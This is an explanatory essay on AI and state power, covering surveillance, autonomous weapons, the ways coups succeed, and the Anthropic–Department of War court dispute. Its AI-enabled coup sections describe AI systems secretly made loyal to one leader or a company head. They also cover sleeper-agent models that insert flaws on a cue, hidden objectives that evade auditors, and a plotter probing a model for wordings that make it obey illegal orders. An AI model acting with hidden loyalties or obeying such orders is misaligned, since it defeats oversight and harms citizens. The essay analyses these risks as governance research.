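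The face-matching systems the police were buying are now dated. Current models can also read messages, describe what happens in a video and write the code for a monitoring tool. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social-media monitoring tool. The account owners had also drafted sales material in which they claimed that the tool's results went to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. OpenAI banned the accounts. The case is evidence of what people are trying to build, but it doesn't establish whether the tool worked.

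Sania and colleagues' comparison suggests that a government doesn't need the newest models to repress people. Weak oversight and access to many databases mattered more in the systems they studied. They chose systems that already worried people and looked only for features that help repression, so their work can't show how often surveillance systems are harmless. One of the six was a welfare-fraud detector that Amsterdam abandoned after tests showed it wrongly flagged more applicants who weren't Dutch.

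### Rivals or instruments?

A company that knows more than the police can decide which laws the police can enforce. Uber did this from about 2014 in cities where its service was illegal or restricted. Its Greyball software used people's locations, payment cards and other data to guess which customers were inspectors trying to catch its drivers. Uber then showed them imaginary cars in the app or cancelled their rides. The New York Times exposed the practice in March 2017, and within a week Uber said it would stop using the tool against officials.

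Companies have also resisted openly. Google has begun to keep more location data on users' phones, so governments can't get it by demanding it from Google. Newspapers reported that in early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, and American officials later pressed Britain to drop the demand. Anthropic has refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

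Companies may become the state's instruments because they have offices, staff and bank accounts that a government can reach, and because they need permission to operate. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to back the communications regulator's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling customers' location data, according to Techdirt's *location data* archive. Authorities in China have more direct methods. Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Chinese face-recognition firms also earn money from the police and may get valuable data from them, so they have little reason to resist.

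On this evidence, companies mostly act as instruments of the governments they depend on. Uber's trick worked only while officials didn't know about it. Google and Apple stayed within the law and changed what they stored or offered, and any company that contests a demand for data does so in the state's own courts. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* predicts that *Chatrie* will give companies stronger grounds for such challenges. When the police lose such a case, they lose some information, but nobody becomes less convinced that the government decides what police may do.

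Companies have more freedom in countries they don't depend on. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search engine for police from billions of photos it took from the internet. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview says European privacy law doesn't apply to it, and it has no European offices for regulators to close. The British government had more power over Apple, which sells many phones in Britain, but still had to deal with the American government. These companies, like SpaceX, depend mainly on the United States, and American agencies can usually get their data.

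A company's data can also help one part of a government get around another's laws without confronting it. Some American states restrict what their police may do with number-plate data. Sania and colleagues report that federal agents have got around these laws by informally asking local Flock users for data. Officers must give a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to check, and Flock itself can't detect misuse.

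### When detection is enough

Better detection doesn't have to weaken people's acceptance of the state. If taxpayers pay willingly only while they think others are paying, as Levi argued, catching more cheats should reassure them. Danish employers report wages to the government, and their employees don't seem to respect it less as a result. Cheap detection can also reach rich people who used to get away with cheating, and it lets a state punish less harshly.

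Effective enforcement removes one reason for rulers to care what people think. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept the state's authority and would obey without enforcement, while the other 40 obey only because they face a 25% chance of a fine. The rulers then start taking bribes and ignoring complaints, and the number who accept their authority falls to 10. All 100 still obey, so the rulers notice no change.

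One day a fault in the system cuts the chance of detection to 15%, too low to deter anyone who obeys out of fear. With 60 believers, 40 people would have broken the rule and the state would have caught about 6 of them. But only 10 believers remain, so 90 people break it. The state catches 13 or 14 but can fine only 10, so each offender's risk of a fine falls to about 11%. Until the fault, fear of detection had kept the others obedient, which hid the loss of acceptance.

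Surveillance may also damage the trust that acceptance depends on. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares East German counties where the Stasi had more informants with similar counties across a regional border where it had fewer. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less, and earned less. Informants were neighbours and colleagues, so cameras and software may do less damage to trust between people, but there is little reason to think they would do less damage to trust in the state.

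In Weber's terms, a state that people obeyed only for fear of being caught would have an enforcement advantage without legitimacy. It would still need officers willing to act on what it found. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The Stasi knew who many of the organisers were, and thousands of police and soldiers waited nearby with live ammunition. Local officials got no clear order from Berlin and let the marchers pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

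## Would autonomous weapons free a ruler from needing people's cooperation?

The soldiers who waited near the Leipzig march in October 1989 didn't shoot. East Germany's rulers could use force only through other people, so every officer in the chain of command could hesitate. Hume thought every ruler had this problem, since even a sultan has to keep his guards' good opinion.

If weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves obeyed only the ruler, he could threaten people who refused to work without first persuading an army to do it. He would still need most of the population to work, because the weapons wouldn't grow food or run power stations.

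### When soldiers refuse

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared violent and nonviolent campaigns against states between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%, partly because more people dare to join an unarmed movement. Soldiers ordered to shoot unarmed people are also more likely to think about what will happen to them afterwards if they obey. Changing sides is safer too, because a crowd of strikers is less likely than an armed group to kill a soldier who tries to join it.

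In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth says that nonviolent campaigns become "dramatically" more likely to succeed when security forces defect. Chenoweth and Stephan reached the same conclusion in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), but they posted corrected tables for it in April 2026, so the pattern is safer to rely on than any exact figure. Causation may also run the other way, since some soldiers defect because a movement is already winning.

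The Philippines is the best-known success. In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that many Filipinos thought he had stolen. His defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces turned against him and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred men. A Catholic radio station asked people to protect them, and hundreds of thousands came. A column of marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowd. The next day a marine colonel with orders to shell one of the camps stalled, saying his men were still getting into position. A helicopter squadron landed at the camp and joined the rebels. Marcos fled a day later.

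In Beijing in 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters on a spoken order, but his refusal did not stop the crackdown. The army replaced him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. Crowds blocked the first units sent into the city, so the leadership brought in many more, perhaps 200,000 soldiers from all over the country. On the night of 3 June they shot their way through. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand, and witnesses blamed Xu's old army for some of the worst killing.

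Stephan and Chenoweth note that nonviolent movements may have less influence over opponents who differ from them in language, religion or culture. Such movements may have even less influence over robots, which have less in common with a crowd than any soldier does.

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd don't necessarily share its goals. Egypt's army declined to fire on the protesters who brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011. Two years later it overthrew his elected successor, and security forces killed at least 800 people while clearing one protest camp in Cairo. The army's refusal in 2011 showed only that it was unwilling to massacre protesters to keep Mubarak in power.

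### What soldiers expect of one another

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. Few officers want to fight their colleagues, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes the theory in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. It explains why plotters often seize radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. Another tactic is to gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, expecting nobody to object.

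Suppose an army has ten battalions. One backs a coup, and the other nine prefer the existing government, but each of the nine will fight only if it expects at least four of the others to. If the battalion backing the coup takes the radio station and nobody contradicts its announcement, each of the nine expects the rest to stay in their barracks, so they all do. If the president broadcasts first, all nine may fight, even though the balance of forces is the same.

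Very small groups have taken over countries. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers removed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out the 1981 coup.

Singh's theory is hard to test directly, because nobody measures soldiers' expectations during a coup. He relied heavily on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, and those who backed the winner have some reason to say later that they were only following everyone else. But the theory is a better explanation than troop numbers for how ten soldiers could overthrow a government.

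### How many people can say no

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he didn't carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Inside, 190 legislators voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

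A ruler's order to use force usually has to pass through several people before anyone acts on it. Suppose it must pass through five officers, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five pass it on is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If machines do the work of everyone below the first officer, only one person can refuse, and the chance rises to 80%.

| Officers the order must pass | Goes through if one refusal stops it | Goes through if the ruler can try three officers at each post |
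|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 92% |

The last column describes Beijing, where the leadership had two weeks to find a commander who would obey, while Yoon had only about six hours. Refusals to obey therefore protect people best when a ruler has little time, as plotters usually do.

The middle column assumes the officers decide independently. If they all made the same decision, because they had the same training or were waiting for one another, five officers would be no more of an obstacle than one, and the order would go through 80% of the time. In real armies the rate is probably somewhere between 33% and 80%, so replacing officers with machines may remove less protection than the table suggests.

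### How AI could remove the check

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Coups are rare in established democracies, largely because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. Forethought argues that AI could overcome this obstacle in three ways, all of which would need AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

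The first is to make machines openly loyal to one leader. Suppose two rival countries replace soldiers with robots because each is afraid of falling behind. The head of state, who is often commander-in-chief, can argue that the robots should follow his orders. The makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out, even though he may not have been planning a coup when the army bought them. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

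The second way is secret. The head of an AI company who has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems could tell those systems to build the next model so that it serves him while appearing to serve its customers. That model would help build the next one, and so on, until later models were designing or steering an army's weapons. The army may test those weapons carefully and find nothing, because the tampering happened several generations earlier inside a company it doesn't control.

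Researchers have already built crude versions of this. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic published a paper on "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. These models reacted to a fixed cue and weren't advancing anybody's interests. Training a model to do that would be much harder. Forethought described the deception in such models as basic and easy to discover.

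Auditors' chances of finding a hidden objective in a weapon's software may depend on how much of the system they can inspect. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. An army that buys finished weapons could easily have access as limited as the fourth team's.

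The third way is exclusive access. If the strongest AI is far ahead of the rest and only a few people can use it, they could ask it to plan a takeover, hack the weapons an army already has, or design new ones in secret. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Building weapons in secret is the only military route that would work against an army without robots.

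Some of this is closer than when the report came out, now that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their best hacking tools. But Anthropic shared its tool with dozens of outside organisations, while Forethought worries about only a few people having access.

### What autonomous weapons can do now

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons systems as ones that select and attack targets by processing sensor data, without relying on human input. Such weapons have existed for decades. Phalanx guns on American warships can shoot down incoming missiles without a person picking each one, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it. They work because missiles and radars are fairly easy to recognise, but mistakes still happen. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for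 a missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

Picking out a person as an enemy is much harder, and in Ukraine people still mostly do it. Pilots steer small explosive drones by video link, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone arrives. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that steers them over the last stretch, after the pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots, which soldiers steered from a distance.

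Evidence that machines have chosen human targets on their own is thinner. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, set to attack without a link to an operator, but they didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that treaty supporters pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but "AI-powered" can include software that only suggests targets to people.

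Human approval can also be cursory. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed this account. Someone who approves a strike every 20 seconds still counts as part of the chain of command, but he has little time to notice that an order is unlawful, so his chance of refusing is probably well below 20%.

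American policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

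These rules are a sensible defence against weapons that do something their commanders didn't intend, but in a coup the weapons would be doing what a commander intended. The rules leave him and his operators to judge whether an order is lawful.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a convention that restricts weapons judged indiscriminate or excessively cruel. The convention's latest five-yearly review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, which UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted this year.

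The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blame the United States.

Supporters of a treaty did make some progress, since the group of government experts that will draft the text may recommend that it be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, so a large majority could in principle write a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines in 1997. But the countries most likely to build these weapons could decline to sign it.

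Even a strict agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would probably do little about a ruler who used them on his own people. The convention originally covered only wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the countries that accept it, but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A president who sent armed robots against demonstrators would still have to worry about his own country's laws and human rights treaties, but he might by then control the courts.

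### Fuel, spare parts and food

Autonomous weapons would still need people to supply and repair them, and those people could refuse to work. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator, a remotely piloted drone, in the air around the clock.

Forethought replies that machines could eventually do the physical work as well. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, but concedes that robots need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task.

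The objection is weaker against a coup than against the rule that follows, because a mechanics' strike might take weeks to ground a fleet of drones and a coup can be over in a day. Ruling a country takes much longer and involves far more people. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. He thinks that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needed. Until it can, a ruler with robot soldiers would have the same trouble holding a district as the contractors in Haiti.

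A ruler may also depend less on his people for money. Forethought compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Neither depends on the incomes of ordinary citizens, so both have less reason to keep them prosperous or listen to them.

### Rival units

Armies are unlikely to replace every soldier at once or to buy every robot from one firm. Some suppliers may refuse to take part, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the US government use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The remaining soldiers and other firms' robots could oppose a ruler who misused the robots he controlled.

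Forethought answers that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson says on the AXRP podcast that 10% of an army's machines would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

That is a good reply, but whoever designs the loyal 90% faces a dilemma. If those machines stand still whenever the law is unclear, they can't stop machines that keep acting. If they fight other units of their own army whenever they classify a situation as a coup, they could start a civil war by mistake. Human soldiers face the same choice, and Singh's work suggests that they mostly wait to see who wins.

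An officer who would resist a coup if others did may stay in his barracks because he doubts they will. A robot could instead be trained to defend the legislature against armed attack whatever other units were doing, and a false radio announcement that the coup had succeeded would not stop it. Plotters would have to defeat the robot, which is much harder than discouraging an officer.

Governments have long kept rival forces, such as a presidential guard outside the army's control, so that they depend less on the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke the army into attempting a coup. A ruler who began handing the army's work to autonomous weapons might provoke it too, well before he had enough of them to defeat it.

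### Jamming and hacking

Opponents could also try to jam the machines or take them over. Jamming works against a weapon that needs a radio signal from its operator. In the war in Ukraine, armies have responded since 2024 by connecting drones to their pilots with thin optical fibres, which radio signals can't jam. They also let software fly the drone when the signal fails, which removes the pilot from the last part of the attack. So the more an opponent relies on jamming, the more reason an army has to build weapons that need no human contact.

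Hacking helps whichever side is better at it, and resistance groups are unlikely to have the best tools. Forethought lists hacking as a route to a coup. It suggests that if one company's AI systems had designed most of an army's weapons, the weapons might share the same flaws, and a plotter with the best hacking tools could disable some of them and seize the rest.

### Soldiers that obey the law

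The most hopeful objection is that AI might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Soldiers, unlike machines, have careers and families to worry about, and many have carried out massacres. If developers built a machine that refused 95% of unlawful orders, that one machine would stop more of them than the chain of five officers, which stops 67%.

Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law but doubts this will be easy to arrange. The law is often unclear in the cases that matter, as when a president and a court each say the other is acting illegally. An AI system may also have less information about current events than a soldier who has read the news, so a commander could deceive it. And an AI system that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that a human officer would reject.

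A plotter with his own copy of the system could look for such loopholes in private. Suppose each new way of wording or justifying an illegal order has an independent 1% chance of getting the machines to obey. If he tries 300 versions on his copy, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, whereas he would be arrested long before he could try 300 arguments on his generals. He can then send the working version to every robot in the army, and they will probably all obey because they run the same model.

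So the same system could be a better or worse check than soldiers, depending on who can practise tricking it and, just as importantly, who can change it. China's leaders took about two weeks to replace Xu Qinxian and the first wave of troops, but a ruler who controlled his robot army's software might need only an update. Law-following AI would also have to stay within its limits when nobody was trying to trick it. An early version of GPT-6 Astra often failed to do this in the British government's hacking tests.

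## Could an AI company overpower its own government?

A ruler whose army ran on AI would need somebody to train its software, and in the United States a few private companies train all the best models. The East India Company never escaped the British state's control because it relied on the state for law, money, supplies, territory and the obedience of its officers. AI companies rely on their governments for much the same things. The argument that one of them could still overpower its government depends mostly on how fast AI improves.

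### Cotra's argument

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an American researcher who forecasts AI progress, starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software companies already need AI to find and repair flaws before attackers' AI finds them. She expects that people will also need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and drones that can hunt down a particular person, and that eventually every army will depend wholly on AI to defend itself against other armies' AI.

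She next considers the gap between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years, so a customer unhappy with one can switch to another. But if AI systems become able to do AI research and speed it up enormously, a company a few months ahead at that point could soon have AI so much better than its competitors' that neither ordinary institutions nor any other company's AI could defend against it.

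Cotra sees two ways the company could then gain power over its government. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the army, which would have no other good enough supplier. She compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

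| Step in the argument | Observed or forecast? |
|---|---|
| Defenders need AI against attackers' AI | Observed in software security, forecast elsewhere |
| The leading companies are only months apart | Observed |
| AI speeds up AI research enormously | Forecast |
| A lead of months becomes a huge gap | Forecast, and depends on the previous step |
| Police and army rely on one supplier | Forecast; the Pentagon still had a choice in early 2026 |
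| The company develops its own weapons | Forecast |

AI companies already use their models to write code, which speeds up part of their work. Cotra's argument requires a much larger speedup, and she says the outcome depends heavily on how quickly that speedup arrives.

### How three months could become thirty

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and each makes one unit of progress a month. A then reaches the point where AI does the research, and its pace rises to ten units a month. When B reaches the same point three months later, A is 30 units ahead. From then on both advance at ten units a month, so B stays three months behind, but that gap now equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

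If the pace only doubled, the gap would be 6 units, which a government could probably tolerate. The speed-up could be small because researchers have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If waiting takes half of their time, and thinking and writing code takes the other half, research would go only twice as fast even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly. AI might also need fewer experiments by choosing better ones, which would raise the limit, but nobody knows by how much.

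The example also assumes that B can't copy A. In practice, B could hire A's staff, steal its model, or train its own model on the answers A's model gives customers. A company that kept its best model to itself would be harder to copy, so a lead would also last longer on the second of Cotra's two routes.

### Could the government stop it in time?

Forethought, the institute behind the report on AI-enabled coups, published one author's estimates on 26 November 2026. The author estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control, and about 8% that this happens by a route involving only a company leader. The author considers the company route less likely because the government can see what a company is doing and stop it.

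The estimates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, arrives this century, and that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the risk from the company route at only about 4%. These numbers are guesses, with no past takeovers by AI companies to check them against, so their ranking is more useful than their exact values. About two-thirds of the 23% comes from routes that involve someone other than a company leader, such as a head of government.

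The reason given for the lower figure is a good one if a company defies the government openly. It can't hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Its employees can talk to the police or the newspapers, and its chief executive has no soldiers to stop officers from arresting him.

A secret project is harder to stop because the government has to notice it before it can act. If the government has a 20% chance of noticing the project, its officers obey orders 90% of the time, and they win 99% of the time when they obey, the government stops the project about 18% of the time. Even an inspector who sees the data centre may not know what its computers are working on.

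Cotra proposes two remedies for this weakness. The first would require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, so that no company could keep its best AI to itself. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly retrain the models. A third party would have to check compliance with both. She also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe.

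The second remedy looks better than the first. A strict rule that companies must sell whatever they use would have forced Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, including hackers, in April 2026. An exception for dangerous models would exempt exactly the models Cotra worries about.

### Anthropic refuses the Department of War

The clearest contest so far between an AI company and its government began as a contract dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

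According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), one of two court rulings on the dispute, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude. It already let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

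On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers who would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

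More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and went further, saying that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed a transition of up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

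Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. Meanwhile, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### Two courts, two laws

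Anthropic sued in California over the first law and in Washington, D.C. over the second. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in the California case. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

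Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. But she held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary.

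The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. Its ban on the two uses was only a term in the contract. Lin also thought the government's behaviour showed that it didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed a measure that would treat it as essential to national security.

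The second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went the other way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 25 September decision for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it in ways that disrupt its use. The majority held that a supplier can do this without any bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and more than once this had stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

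The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's opinions. It found that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards gave the company due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation, and that Congress hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

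Both rulings stand for now because they apply different laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the department may keep Anthropic out of its own systems and the work contractors do for the department.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court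 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts also focused on different periods. Lin considered the time after delivery, when Anthropic could do nothing to a model. Katsas worried about what the company might have trained into a model before delivery. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

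Katsas's worry is real, since buyers can test a model but can't read its training as they could a contract. At a hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" could still deliver a model that refused some of them, by accident or on purpose. Excluding Anthropic removed a company that said openly what its model wouldn't do, and left the department with the same difficulty checking the others.

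### A private veto or a threat to private property?

The quarrel started an argument about what a state can tolerate. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith treats the quarrel as a power struggle between the corporation and the nation-state. He titles his discussion "The nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force" and quotes at length from two writers who disagree about it.

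Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, takes the state's side. He points out that voters elected the president, not Amodei. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson responds that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He admits that current models don't rival the military. But if Amodei is right about where AI is going, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that might, and the company should accept a "subservient position".

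Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, agrees that private firms probably shouldn't set limits of this kind on the military. But two administrations had accepted the limits before one changed its mind, and Ball argues that the government should have canceled the contract and explained why. By threatening to ruin the company instead, he says, the government told every investor in America to do business on its terms or lose their business. Ball thinks this leaves nothing of private property, and he calls the episode a "death rattle" of the old republic.

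Thompson's argument is weaker in this case than it seems. Anthropic never claimed a right to use force or to stop anyone else from using it. Amodei said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A gunmaker that refuses to sell to the army isn't challenging the army's right to shoot. Refusing to sell amounts to a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had plenty of alternatives.

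Supporters of the department have a stronger point about companies that sell and then set conditions. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, says a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An army at war might need months to replace a model that refused an order. This is a good reason for a government to insist on its terms before it depends on a product, or to buy from someone else. It doesn't justify making military contractors stop using Claude for non-military work, which was one of the measures Lin struck down.

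Thompson's reliance on elections is also incomplete. In Weber's account of legal authority, people owe obedience to an office only within its powers, and Lin found that the president and Hegseth had exceeded theirs. An elected government that punishes companies for criticism is harder to describe as the public's representative in the dispute.

The appeals court's reading may worry other suppliers more than the dispute did. National Law Review suggests that the reading could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, since this too would deny the government the use of a product. If the reading survives, every contractor will depend more on the government's goodwill.

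### Who needed whom?

Like the East India Company, Anthropic fails the test of independence. It exists under American law and relies on that law to enforce its contracts, and even when it resisted the government, it did so through two lawsuits. American police can reach its offices and staff. Hegseth's announcement, if strictly enforced, could also have cut off its supplies from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and Smith thought that could kill the company outright.

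The evidence on money and staff is less clear. The department's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so Anthropic could do without it. According to National Law Review, the appeals court noted that investors had reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin gave little weight to the company's growth after March, because her injunction had already blocked the broader ban. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, but that is little evidence of whether anyone would obey a company that defied the judges.

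Yet the government didn't get what it wanted either. It never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The government shut the company out of its systems but didn't make the company serve it. Nobody used force, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a company tried to overpower its government.

An AI company can gain bargaining power over its government without becoming any stronger in a fight, if the government depends on its model. Suppose the best model is worth 100 a year to an army and the next best is worth 95. If the government punishes the company that makes the best model by banning it, the army loses 5, so the company can't demand much. If the next best is worth only 20, the army loses 80, and the company can ask for almost that much in money or in conditions.

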